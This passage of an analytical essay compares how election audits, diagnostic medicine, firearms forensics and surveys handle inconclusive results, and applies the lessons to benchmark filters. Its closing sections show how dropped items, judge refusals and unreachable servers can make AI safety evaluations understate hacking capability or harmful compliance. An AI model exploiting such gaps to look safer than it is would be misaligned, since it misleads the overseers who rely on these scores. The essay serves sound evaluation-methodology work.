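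Officials don't need the exact number of ballots cast, but they do need an upper limit, such as the number of signatures in the poll books. Without one, there could be enough missing ballots to have elected any candidate. A benchmark builder who never recorded how many candidate items the filter discarded has the same problem.

The rule is supported more by a proof than by long experience. According to Stark, he and his colleagues wrote the first audit software to include it, and they tried it in San Francisco in November 2019. *MERGE* (2024) proposes a system for people who vote in person far from home, which would apply the rule to paper ballots that are delayed or lost in the post.

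### The cost in extra counting

If the manifest is accurate and the limit on the number of ballots is exact, the rule costs nothing. Otherwise, officials have to examine more ballots. *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of course notes, gives a formula for comparison audits. If the only discrepancies are missing ballots, each scored as a two-vote error, officials can stop when

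n × ln(1 − μ / 2γ) − m × ln(1 − 1/γ) < ln(α)

Here n is the number of draws, m is the number of draws that led to a missing ballot, μ is the margin as a share of all ballots, and α is the risk limit. The constant γ is slightly above 1 (1.03905 in the notes) so that a single two-vote error doesn't force a full hand count.

With a 5% margin and a 5% risk limit, officials can stop after 124 draws if they find every ballot and each one matches its record. One missing ballot raises this to 258 draws, and two raise it to 393. With a 1% margin, one missing ballot raises the number from 622 to 1,302.

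Counting missing ballots as errors can force a full hand count even when too few are missing to change the result. With the 5% margin, the audit is expected to end in a full hand count if more than about 0.7% of draws lead to missing ballots. Missing ballots could have reversed the result only if they made up at least 2.5% of the total, and then only if the machine had given every one of those votes to the wrong candidate.

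Officials can limit the extra draws by assuming the worst only about what they don't know. Stark does this with the machine's records. If the machine recorded no vote for a missing ballot, the worst possibility is that it failed to record a vote for the loser, which is a one-vote error. By the same formula, this raises the number of draws from 124 to only 150. Running the models on undecided items narrows a benchmark's worst-case bounds in a similar way.

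### Does the rule work for benchmarks?

The auditors' rule also works well for claims about a benchmark's quality. A builder might claim that no more than 5% of the items are flawed and have experts review a random sample of 60. If the experts cannot settle whether an item is sound, the builder counts it as flawed. As in a financial audit, there is a single claim to test, counting an unresolved item as an error clearly works against that claim, and further review can correct a count that is too pessimistic.

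A fail-closed filter does not count undecided items against the published score, although its name sounds strict. It is more like an auditor who drops the missing invoices. In the example, dropping them gave nearly the same error rate as assuming they were correct.

Counting a missing grade as a failure is closer to what auditors do, and it is cautious when the claim is that a model scores at least a certain amount. It is not cautious when the claim is that a model cannot do something, or that another model is better. Suppose two models take a 100-item test. The first gets 70 right and 25 wrong, and the grader fails on the other 5. The second gets 72 right and 28 wrong. If missing grades count as failures, the second model wins by 72 to 70. But the first could have scored as high as 75, so the rule favors the claim that the second model is better.

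Elections with several candidates suggest a partial solution. Stark tests a separate claim for each losing candidate. A missing ballot counts as a vote for Bob when officials test whether Alice beat Bob, and as a vote for Carol when they test whether Alice beat Carol. No real ballot in an ordinary election could count for both Bob and Carol, but these assumptions make each test conservative. A benchmark builder could test whether one model is the best of ten by comparing it with each of the other nine, counting every missing grade against it each time.

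These nine tests need no correction for multiple testing. If the model is not the best, at least one of the nine claims is false. A false claim has at most a 5% chance of passing its test, so the chance that all nine pass is also at most 5%. This limit no longer holds if the builder tests all 45 pairs among the ten models and reports whichever results pass, because each false claim then has its own chance of being reported.

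The builder also cannot turn these tests into an ordinary table of scores, because how a missing grade counts depends on the claim being tested. A missing grade for the first model counts as a failure when the claim is that the first model beats the second, and as a success when the claim is that the second beats the first. Sometimes neither claim passes, as in the earlier example of two models with 200 undecided items.

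Election officials who cannot confirm a result can count the ballots by hand. Benchmark builders can sometimes do something similar by having experts review every undecided item or regrade every answer. But if a task's environment crashes on every attempt, there may be no answer to regrade, and the pessimistic assumption then stays in place indefinitely.

Even in elections, the least favourable ballot is not always obvious. In some voting systems, voters rank the candidates and the weakest are eliminated in rounds, so an extra vote for one loser can change who is eliminated next. Bañuelos and Stark did not extend their method to such systems. *Doing More With Less* (2025) discusses audits that avoid the problem by treating every mismatch between a ballot and its record as the most serious error possible. This approach is simple but ignores how much each mismatch matters.

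The argument about who controls the records applies more to some missing benchmark results than to others. A company being audited may be able to lose an invoice, but a model's developer usually cannot influence whether someone else's filter crashes. Developers have some control when they run the tests themselves. An auditor would count the 23 SWE-bench Verified tasks missing from OpenAI's run of GPT-5 as failures, unless other evidence showed how the model did on them. The auditor would not need to suspect bad faith, since the rule applies equally to honest companies. Epoch AI used another laboratory's results to check its own omitted tasks, which is close to what auditors call an alternative procedure.

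## Medicine, forensic science and surveys: what to do with inconclusive results

Auditors can count a missing record as an error because the claim they are testing can be wrong in only one obvious way. A medical test can miss a disease or report one that the patient doesn't have, so someone has to decide which kind of error an inconclusive result would count as.

Medical researchers measure a test's sensitivity and specificity separately. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. To calculate either, researchers compare the test's results with those of a reference standard, the best available method of establishing who has the disease.

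Suppose 100 patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 80 of them, negative for 10 and inconclusive for 10. If researchers leave out the inconclusive results, sensitivity is 80 out of 90, or 88.9%. If they count those patients as missed, it is 80 out of 100, or 80%. If doctors would send everyone with an inconclusive result for further tests, the researchers could count those results as positive, which gives 90%.

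All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures how often the test is right about sick patients when it gives a conclusive result. The second measures how many sick patients the test identifies without help, and the third measures how many get further attention.

A benchmark filter is a kind of test for flawed items, so the same arithmetic applies. If it rejects 80 of 100 flawed items, accepts 10 and leaves 10 undecided, it keeps out 90 if it drops the undecided items (fail-closed) and 80 if it keeps them (fail-open). A builder who left the undecided items out of the calculation would report that the filter catches 88.9% of flawed items (80 of 90), but the actual rate is 90% or 80%, depending on the default.

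### A scan that looked almost perfect

In *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (2013), a guide in the medical journal BMJ to inconclusive results, Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. Their example is a study of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, as a test for bladder cancer.

| Scan result | Patients with cancer | Patients without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
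| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

Without the 111 inconclusive results, the scan has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of almost 100%. Of the patients with a positive scan, 99% have cancer. But patients with an unclear scan would still need a cystoscopy, an examination of the bladder with a camera, because missing a cancer is so harmful. Shinkins and colleagues therefore count unclear scans as positive. Sensitivity hardly changes, at 95%, but specificity falls to 83%, and only 58% of the patients counted as positive have cancer.

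An inconclusive scan was evidence against cancer, though too weak to justify discharging a patient. About 20% of all the patients had cancer, compared with 9% of those with an inconclusive scan and 1.6% of those with a negative one. Excluding the patients with inconclusive scans removes 17% of the people without cancer and only 7% of those with it.

Shinkins and colleagues distinguish these results from failed tests. A laboratory can usually repeat a test if skin bacteria contaminated the urine sample, but repeating a working test that gave a borderline result should give another borderline result. In the bladder study, the researchers excluded five scans that had failed for technical reasons, after finding that the failures were unrelated to cancer, and reported the causes. Benchmark builders can make the same distinction between an environment that ran out of memory and a panel of judges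 that split evenly.

A technical failure can still be related to the disease. Shinkins and colleagues cite a heart ultrasound study in which whether doctors could interpret the image was related to the weight of a valve, which increases as calcium builds up. Similarly, rerunning a crashed filter is uninformative if long tasks cause the crashes.

Their recommendations are mostly about disclosure. Researchers should report how many results were uninterpretable or missing, and why, with separate counts for patients with and without the disease. They should report borderline results on the test's original scale before grouping them. The main analysis should match how doctors will use the test. Researchers who exclude valid inconclusive results should add a second calculation that includes them.

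In their view, it is not enough to report the share of patients who got a definite result (85% in the bladder study) as a separate figure, because readers may look only at the familiar measures, and researchers who pool several studies usually combine only sensitivity and specificity. Readers could just as easily overlook a count of undecided items published below a benchmark's headline score.

A benchmark builder who has experts review a sample of candidates can publish a version of the table above. For example, a builder might have 100 flawed items and 100 sound ones, with these results:

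| Filter's verdict | Flawed items | Sound items |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 80 | 5 |
| Undecided | 10 | 20 |
| Accept | 10 | 75 |

Failing closed instead of open would exclude 10 more flawed items but also 20 more sound ones. A table with only two rows would not show this tradeoff. Benchmark builders, however, rarely have anything as good as a medical reference standard, and the experts may also be unable to decide on some items.

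### What researchers are supposed to report, and what they report

The main checklist for studies of medical tests is STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy). *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) sets out the current version, which lists 30 items that researchers should report. One is how they handled indeterminate results from either the test or the reference standard. Others cover missing data, a diagram of how many participants reached each stage, and a table of test results against the reference standard.

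The checklist does not prescribe a rule. *Indeterminate results*, an explanation published by the EQUATOR Network, which promotes better reporting of health research, describes options that include ignoring indeterminate results, making them a separate category, and assuming the best or the worst about all of them. According to the explanation, ignoring them can bias a study's results unless they occur at random, and some tests give indeterminate results as often as 40% of the time.

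The worst-case option counts an unclear result as negative if the patient is sick and as positive if the patient is healthy. This requires already knowing who is sick, so no doctor could follow the rule, and it is useful only as a bound. For the bladder scan, the worst case gives a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 83.0%, while the best case gives 94.6% and 99.8%.

Many researchers don't report how they handled inconclusive results. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies and found that 35% of the studies reported adequately on such results. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across the reviews, perhaps partly because the reviewers applied their checklist differently. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, cite a finding that 40% of studies of coronary CT angiography, a scan of the heart's arteries,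 excluded inconclusive results from the analysis.

Encouraging researchers to use the STARD checklist may not help much. The journal *European Radiology* began to recommend it in mid-2017. In *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (2022), Stahl, Tietz and colleagues compared the journal's studies from 2015 and 2019. The share with a participant diagram rose from 21% to 50%, but only 7 of 42 studies in 2015 and 4 of 72 in 2019 explained how the researchers had handled indeterminate results. Those numbers are too small to show a real decline, and some of the studies may have had no indeterminate results. Still, the lack of any sign of improvement on this item suggests that a voluntary checklist for benchmark builders could also fail to get them to report how they handle undecided items.

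Researchers also still use opposite rules for inconclusive results. *Diagnostic Performance of the MeMed BV Test*, which pools studies of a test for telling bacterial from viral infections, leaves equivocal results out of sensitivity and specificity because the original studies did. *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, which tests software that classifies dental scans, counts a reply of "N/A" as incorrect and keeps all 59 patients in the denominator. The researchers chose this rule in advance and say that it follows STARD's recommendations, but the checklist only requires them to state which rule they used. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025), a newer version for AI-based tests, has 18 new or modified items.

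### When leaving results out is defensible

Not everyone agrees that exclusion makes a test look too good. Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, reanalysed 26 studies of coronary CT angiography in which some of the scans were unreadable. Their estimates depend heavily on the rule:

| Treatment of unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
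|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Counted as errors | 91.7% | 76.2% |

An earlier analysis of the same studies recommended counting unreadable scans as errors, to avoid overstating the test's accuracy. Ma and colleagues argue that this can understate accuracy. Suppose a scan would detect 90% of 1,000 sick patients, but 100 of the images are unreadable for reasons unrelated to what they would have shown. Leaving out the unreadable scans gives 810 positives out of 900, the correct 90%, while counting them as errors gives 810 out of 1,000, or 81%.

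The argument still holds if unreadable scans are more common among sick patients than healthy ones, because researchers calculate sensitivity only among the sick and specificity only among the healthy. But excluding those scans lowers the proportion of sick patients in the study, which distorts the share of positive results that are correct.

Ma and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data. In most of their scenarios, counting unreadable scans as errors lowered the estimated sensitivity by about an eighth, while leaving them out caused almost no bias. However, they assumed that, among patients with the same disease status, unreadable scans would have given the same mix of results as readable ones. The simulations can't show that this assumption holds for real patients. If arteries that are hard to image also have disease that is hard to see, leaving out unreadable scans will still make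 the test look more accurate than it is. Fail-closed filtering relies on the same kind of assumption.

The two sides also measure somewhat different things. A hospital can leave out unreadable scans if it wants to know how well doctors interpret readable ones, but it needs to include them if it wants to know what will happen when it orders a scan for every patient.

The rule for handling inconclusive results can affect one use of a test and not another. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* covers patients who were candidates for a heart valve replacement. Of 285 blood vessels, 78 could not be evaluated. Including them lowered overall accuracy from 87% to 66%, and the share of positive results that were correct fell from 56% to 27%. The share of negative results that were correct stayed at 95%, which implies that the researchers counted the unclear vessels as positive. Someone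 who uses the scan only to rule out disease can therefore trust a negative result as much as before, but fewer patients will get one than the analysis without the unclear vessels suggests.

### The dispute over firearms examiners

Firearms examiners compare the marks on bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether they came from the same gun. They can report an identification (the same gun), an elimination (a different gun) or an inconclusive comparison. Researchers measure how often examiners are wrong by running "black box" studies, in which examiners judge pairs whose true source only the researchers know.

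In an invented example, an examiner looks at 100 pairs from different guns, eliminates 40, calls 58 inconclusive and wrongly identifies 2. The error rate is 2% (2 out of 100) if the inconclusive answers stay in the denominator but don't count as errors, 4.8% (2 out of 42) if they are left out, and 60% (60 out of 100) if they count as errors.

*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports one of the largest such studies, often called Ames II, in which 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons. The estimated false identification rate was 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases, and the false elimination rate was 2.87% and 1.87% respectively. According to *A call for open science in forensics*, which criticises the study, well over 40% of the comparisons were inconclusive.

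*Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021), an earlier report of the same research, counts 112 definite errors. With these totals, and 40% as a minimum for the inconclusive share, we can estimate the overall error rate under each rule:

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| In the denominator, not errors | 112 / 8,640 | 1.3% |
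| Left out | 112 / 5,184 | At least 2.2% |
| Counted as errors | 3,568 / 8,640 | At least 41% |

These figures are too crude to use in court because they combine bullets with cartridge cases and false identifications with false eliminations. But they show how much the error rate depends on how inconclusive answers are counted. If 40% of the answers were inconclusive, leaving them out of the denominator less than doubles the error rate, whereas counting them as errors multiplies it by more than 30.

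#### Can "inconclusive" be a mistake?

The case for not counting these answers as errors is that an examiner who calls a comparison inconclusive makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet, and so can't have made a false one. Some bullets are too damaged to compare, and a careful examiner should say so. Counting that answer as an error would encourage guessing, which is dangerous in a criminal case. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025) lists Arkes and Koehler among those who argue that researchers may ignore inconclusive answers when calculating error rates.

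Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) defend a similar position in *Reply to Kukucka*, about their own study of handwriting examiners. A critic had accused them of in effect counting inconclusive answers as correct. They replied that these answers count neither as errors in the error rates nor as correct in the rates of correct answers. In the invented example above, the examiner would have an error rate of 2% and a correct-elimination rate of only 40%. This is a fair defence of the full set of results, but it is less convincing as a defence of quoting the 2% alone, because an examiner who called every comparison inconclusive would have an error rate of zero.

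Dror and Scurich made the best-known case against this practice in 2020. As Biedermann (2021) explains in a response, they distinguish inconclusive evidence (pairs that are difficult to classify) from inconclusive decisions (examiners' answers). If an examiner reports "inconclusive" when the marks are clear enough to support an identification, the answer may be an error in their view, even though it makes no false claim about the gun. According to *The Neglected Error* (2024), Scurich later wrote that inconclusive answers are not "a pass". The paper adds that examiners could lower their rate of false eliminations by reporting doubtful eliminations as inconclusive.

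To apply the distinction, researchers need to know which pairs were truly inconclusive. Knowing which gun fired each bullet isn't enough, because two bullets from the same gun may still share too few marks. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a commercial proficiency test in which almost half of the answers were inconclusive. The examiners' professional association said in a report that laboratories should question inappropriate inconclusive answers, but it gave no criteria for recognising them. Without criteria, a researcher who follows Dror and Scurich can say that some inconclusive answers are probably errors, but not how many.

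Some evidence suggests that examiners' answers depend on more than the marks. In *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2021) re-examined several studies and found that the rate of inconclusive answers differed starkly between regions with different norms for training and reporting. In some regions, examiners also gave inconclusive answers notably more often for pairs from different guns than for pairs from the same gun. Hofmann and colleagues propose a common method of calculating error rates to reduce the effect of this difference.

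The imbalance matters to defendants. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) also found that inconclusive answers were frequent, especially for pairs from different guns. Suppose examiners give an inconclusive answer on half of the pairs from different guns and a quarter of the pairs from the same gun. An inconclusive answer then doubles the odds that the guns were different. Like an inconclusive bladder scan, it is weak evidence for one of the two verdicts. Guyll and colleagues therefore argue that prosecutors should disclose inconclusive results to the defence.

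The conditions of a study can also produce inconclusive answers that would not occur in a laboratory. Some examiners in Ames II commented that they could not follow their normal procedures, and *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* gives the example of not having the gun to fire more test shots. This is a good reason not to treat the study's inconclusive rate as the rate in real cases. The study's error rate may not apply to real cases either, since examiners could answer "inconclusive" on the comparisons they found hardest.

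Neither counting every inconclusive answer as an error nor counting none seems defensible as a single measure of accuracy. The first rule penalizes examiners for admitting that the evidence is poor, and the second lets them lower their error rate by answering less often. Researchers can instead publish the number of identifications, eliminations and inconclusive answers for each type of pair, so that readers can calculate the error rate under any rule. Benchmark developers can do the same with missing grades, as long as they state the denominator. For example, a score of 100% on two readable answers would not mislead readers if developers reported it as "2 correct, 0 incorrect, 998 unreadable".

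Benchmark builders can also give the same items to many judges more cheaply than forensic researchers can. If most judges are unsure about the same few items, the items are probably ambiguous. A judge that is unsure about many items the others find easy probably has a high threshold for answering. The medical questions that only two of the 25 judges in *JudgeSense* refused are an example of this second pattern.

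### Surveys: how many of the unknown cases belong?

Survey researchers have a problem much like that of undecided items. When nobody answers a phone number, they can't tell whether the survey has lost a respondent, because the number may belong to a household that should be in the survey, or it may be a business or disconnected number that should not.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) publishes standard rules for these cases. As AAPOR's *Standard Definitions Webinar Final Slides Handout* (2024) explains, every case goes into one of four categories: completed interviews, eligible cases without an interview, cases of unknown eligibility, and ineligible cases. The response rate is the share of eligible cases that produced an interview, so ineligible cases don't count, and the result depends on how many of the unknown cases are eligible:

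Response rate = I / (I + N + e × U)

Here I is the number of interviews, N is the number of eligible cases without an interview, U is the number of unknown cases, and e is the estimated share of unknown cases that are eligible. This is a simplified form of AAPOR's "response rate 3". Dutwin and Buskirk (2016) give the full formula in *October 4 Webinar Handouts for participants*, with separate terms for partial interviews, refusals and other kinds of non-response.

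Suppose that a survey has 600 interviews, 200 eligible non-responses and 400 unknown cases:

| Share of unknown cases assumed eligible | Calculation | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 600 / 1,200 | 50% |
| Half | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| None | 600 / 800 | 75% |

The same fieldwork can therefore give a response rate of 50% or 75%. A company that wants its survey to look good has a reason to assume that few of the unknown cases are eligible. AAPOR's *Estimating the Eligibility Status of Cases with Unknown Eligibility* (2025) describes several ways of estimating e and warns that the choice can significantly affect the final rates.

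The US Census Bureau restricts this freedom in its own surveys. Under its *Requirements for Calculating and Reporting Response Rates*, a survey may use an estimate of e to adjust its counts only if it has a defensible basis for the estimate, and it must state and justify that basis. One basis the bureau mentions is the assumption that unknown cases are eligible as often as known ones. If the survey above had also found 200 ineligible numbers, 800 of its 1,000 known cases would be eligible, making e 80% and the response rate 53.6%.

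This estimate may well be too high, since a number that never answers is more likely to be out of use than one where somebody picked up. The same problem arises in benchmarks, where e corresponds to the share of undecided items that are sound. In the earlier hypothetical benchmark, the filter accepted 700 items, rejected 100 and left 200 undecided, half of which were sound. By analogy with a response rate, its coverage is the share of sound candidates that end up in the published benchmark under a fail-closed rule:

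Coverage = 700 / (700 + e × 200)

The true coverage is 87.5%. If the builder assumed that undecided items were sound as often as decided ones, e would be 87.5% instead of 50%, and the estimated coverage would be 80%. This estimate is too low because the undecided items in the example are less often sound than average.

A builder can estimate e better by having experts review a random sample of the undecided items. If they find that 20 of 40 are sound, the 95% margin of error on e is about 15 points, and the estimated coverage is between roughly 84% and 91%. Such a check is seldom as easy in surveys, where cases are often unknown because nobody can reach the household, whereas undecided benchmark items are usually still available to examine.

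Even an exact response rate does not measure bias. AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* cautions that the rate alone can't show how much error non-response has caused, or whether it has caused any. A survey with a 50% response rate can be accurate if the people who answered resemble those who didn't. Coverage has the same limit, because it measures the share of sound items the benchmark kept but not how differently models would have scored on the rest.

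### Removing inattentive respondents

Survey researchers also remove people who did take part. Some respondents click through a questionnaire without reading it, and their answers add noise, much as flawed items do in a benchmark. Researchers therefore include questions that anyone paying attention should get right, and drop respondents who get them wrong.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into groups, give each group a different text to read, and compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for the text, so a difference in the answers is evidence that the text had an effect. Researchers often then ask a question about the text, known as a manipulation check, and drop everyone who answers it incorrectly. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) show in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that this practice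 can cause serious bias.

For example, in an invented experiment, two groups of 1,000 people read different news stories and then say whether they support a new tax. Each group has 500 careful readers, of whom 60% support the tax, and 500 careless ones, of whom 40% do. Neither story changes anyone's opinion, so support is 50% in both groups.

The first story is so long that only careful readers can say afterwards what it was about, while the second is short enough that everyone can. After the researcher drops those who fail this check, the first group has 500 careful readers, with 60% support, and the second still has all 1,000 people, with 50%. The exclusion created the whole 10-point difference, because it removed the less careful readers from the first group only, but the result looks like an effect of the long story.

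Giving respondents the check before they read either story avoids this problem. The same kinds of people then fail in both groups, so those who remain are still comparable, but the result applies only to people who pass such a check.

In a benchmark, the tested model corresponds to the text in the experiment. A filter completed before any model takes the test cannot treat models differently based on their answers, but exclusions based on a tested model's own behaviour can. If an evaluator drops the items that a model refused, crashed on or answered unreadably, each model is scored on a different set of items, just as each group in the experiment kept different people. A model that fails to finish the hardest problems then gets an easier test than one that finishes them and gets some wrong.

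Some filters fall between these cases because they use certain models' results to choose one set of items for every model. For instance, if a builder dropped the faulty tasks that OpenAI found by auditing o3's failures, every model would still take the same test, but o3's score could rise more than the others'.

Fixing the exclusion rules in advance stops a researcher from trying several after seeing the results and picking the one that gives the most attractive answer. A benchmark developer could do the same with rules for missing grades. But a rule fixed in advance can still be biased. The researcher in the invented experiment would have found the same false 10-point effect even if they had publicly promised in advance to drop everyone who failed the later check. A benchmark builder should therefore write the rule before seeing any scores and, where possible, base it only on information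 that exists before the tested models answer.

That isn't always possible, because some faults appear only during testing, such as an environment that crashes when a model runs a particular command. Aronow and colleagues recommend keeping everyone in the analysis and concentrating on what the data show. For a benchmark, that would mean keeping the affected item in the denominator for every model and reporting worst-case bounds. If the evaluator can establish that the item itself is at fault, they can remove it for all models, including those that passed.

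## Choosing a rule for undecided items

A builder who writes the rule before any model takes the test does not know which undecided items are sound. Dropping them by default and keeping them by default therefore both rest on assumptions about them, and an assumption that suits one benchmark can be badly wrong for another.

### The case for dropping

The argument for dropping undecided items has three premises:

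1. Candidates are plentiful, so the builder can afford to lose some.
2. A bad item does more harm than a lost one.
3. The filter's failure to decide has nothing to do with how hard the item is.

A model can write many candidate items on request, but candidates are scarce when each one takes an expert days of work. METR, a group that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes with a given reliability. METR (2026) estimates that finding the horizon for 99% reliability would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a member of the study team said that they had made about as few tasks as they could while keeping acceptable error bars. Even a large supply would not remove the bias, because replacements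 have to pass the same filter, and if the filter times out on long tasks, short ones will replace them.

Benchmarks that models have nearly solved give good support for the second premise. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. In a more extreme hypothetical from METR, if a few broken tasks held every model to 98%, every model's estimated 99% time horizon would be zero.

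In the earlier 1,000-item example, adding one flawed item to the target set lowers the first model's score by 0.083 points, while removing one of the hard sound items raises it by 0.033. The flawed item shifts the score two and a half times as much, but only because the model scores 10% on flawed items. If it scored 70% on them, close to its overall score, adding a flawed item would shift the score about a quarter as much as removing a hard sound one. A benchmark builder can check which case applies by running a few models on items that experts have found to be flawed.

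The third premise holds for a brief outage but little else. In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues used a language model to look for the final answer in each response. It found none in about 2.1% of 72,100 responses to open-ended questions, but almost always found one in responses to multiple-choice questions.

Undecided items can also cluster by subject. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many fields. They certified 668 questions unchanged, revised and certified another 1,143, and left 689 (27.6%) undecided. Among the questions that did not pass unchanged, reviewers considered more than 92% of the mathematics problem statements valid. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they considered 30% or fewer valid and marked most of the rest as uncertain. Dropping the uncertain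 questions would shrink those fields and leave mathematics almost intact. Part of this pattern arises because the reviewers attempted repairs only in fields where they could reliably check the answer.

### The case for admitting

The opposite argument also has three premises:

1. Most undecided items are sound.
2. A benchmark should cover its whole subject.
3. Later review can remove the flawed items that got in.

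The first is plausible if most decided items pass and the filter fails only because of faults in its own equipment. It is much less plausible for a pool like Humanity's Last Exam, where only 668 of the 1,811 questions that Zhai and colleagues could settle passed without revision (some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores). Undecided items may also be worse than average, because an ambiguous question is more likely than a clear one to divide a panel.

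Coverage matters, but an item covers a subject only if it measures something about that subject. Suppose a filter accepts 30 physics questions and leaves 70 undecided, and half of the undecided ones are flawed. Admitting all 70 gives physics 100 questions, but 35 of them are flawed. If the 30 accepted questions resemble the sound ones left out, the builder could instead weight them more heavily so that physics keeps its full share of the score.

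The premise about later review is the weakest. The 689 uncertain questions remained after outside experts, several models and a second group of experts had examined the collection. Some need an authoritative reference that the reviewers lacked, and the experts still disagreed on others. Someone also has to carry out the review, because Epoch AI's experience with FrontierMath suggests that ordinary use finds few of the errors.

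Admitting undecided items has one practical advantage, which is that mistakes are easier to correct. If the builder later finds that an admitted item is flawed, they can delete its grades and recalculate every score in seconds. To restore a dropped item, they would have to run every model again, including models that their developers may have withdrawn. A builder who drops undecided items can get the same advantage by running the models on those items anyway and saving the grades without counting them.

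### A break-even test

When the undecided items are few compared with the accepted ones, the bias formulas reduce to a simple test of which default is better. Admitting gives the smaller error if

p / (1 − p) > |F − A| / |A − S|

Here p is the share of undecided items that are sound, and A, S and F are a model's scores on the accepted, sound undecided and flawed undecided items. With scores of 80%, 50% and 10%, the right-hand side is 70/30, so admitting is better if more than 70% of the undecided items are sound. The exact threshold in the example is two-thirds, because the approximation assumes few undecided items and the example has 200, compared with 700 accepted ones. If the model scored 95% on the flawed items, the break-even share would fall to one-third.

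A builder who knows nothing about these quantities has no good reason to call either default the cautious one.

### "Closed" does not mean "safe"

In safety testing, a scoring error can be dangerous in one direction and only inconvenient in the other. Whether dropping or keeping undecided items leads to the dangerous error depends on the test.

Suppose a developer will add safeguards to a model if it solves at least 70% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark. The filter cannot reach the servers for 10 of the 40 tasks, and the benchmark's builder keeps those tasks. The servers no longer exist, so nobody can solve the 10 tasks, and the highest possible score is 75%. The model solves 24 of the other 30 tasks, or 80%, but its published score is 24 out of 40, or 60%, so the developer adds no safeguards.

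Real tests contain such tasks. Many use "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) excluded nine tasks from one collection, InterCode-CTF. Seven had problems with the servers they depended on, and two required looking at images, which the tested agents could not do. Those two may be sound for a model that can process images, so whether an item is sound can depend on the model being tested. *CTFusion* (2026) examined the 210 challenges in NYU CTF Bench and found 26 with apparent problems. Five of these lacked essential files and could not be repaired, which alone limits the highest possible score to 97.6%.

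Missing grades can also hide a capability. *CTFusion* logged 3,024 attempts by AI agents on this benchmark. The agents succeeded in 158, or 5.2%, but another 870 attempts ended because a program hung. Excluding those 870 raises the success rate to 7.3%. Neither figure is clearly right, because the agents caused some of the hangs, for instance by opening a text editor that waited for input.

Evaluators face a similar choice with refusals. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks by agents based on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. If these attempts count as failures, the score reflects what the model does when someone asks it plainly, and may understate what it could do for someone who found a way around the refusals.

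In a test of harmful compliance, which measures how often a model goes along with harmful requests, dropping undecided items by default can make the model look safer than it is. Suppose a model complies with 8 of 80 moderately harmful requests and 12 of 20 requests about biological weapons, for a compliance rate of 20%. The judge refuses to grade anything about biological weapons. If the builder drops those 20 requests, the published rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%, which is half the true rate.

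The error is more misleading if the judge refuses to grade only those responses that contain dangerous instructions. It would then grade the 8 responses in which the model declined but not the 12 in which the model complied. The published rate would be 8 out of 88, or 9.1%, and the model would appear to have declined every request about biological weapons.

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, used Claude to rate six models' responses to Portuguese prompts from 1 to 10. On two of the six safety prompts, Claude declined to rate any model's response, whatever the response said. The software averaged the other four ratings without a warning, and the same thing had happened in eight earlier sets of results. Every model was missing ratings for the same two prompts, so the comparison between them was even-handed. But their own model's average of 9.0 covered only four prompts,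 and over all six it could have been anywhere from 6.3 to 9.3.

In both kinds of test, a developer who wants to claim that a model is safe can count every unresolved case against that claim. The hacking score becomes 34 out of 40 (85%) and the compliance rate becomes 28 out of 100. Both are too high, but they give the developer a reason to investigate before relying on the lower figures. They work better as upper bounds than as headline scores, because under this rule a test with enough broken tasks would make every model look dangerous.

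### Alternatives to a default

Builders can often avoid applying a default. The easiest way is to run the filter again, which works for outages but often fails when the judge itself is the problem. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts when someone rewords a safety policy without changing its meaning. They allowed up to two retries, yet Gemini-3-Flash still gave malformed replies on 55 of 300 items. A better reply format may help more than further retries. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, fewer than 0.01% of 486,620 grading calls needed a lenient reading of the judge's reply, although that audit used a different judge.

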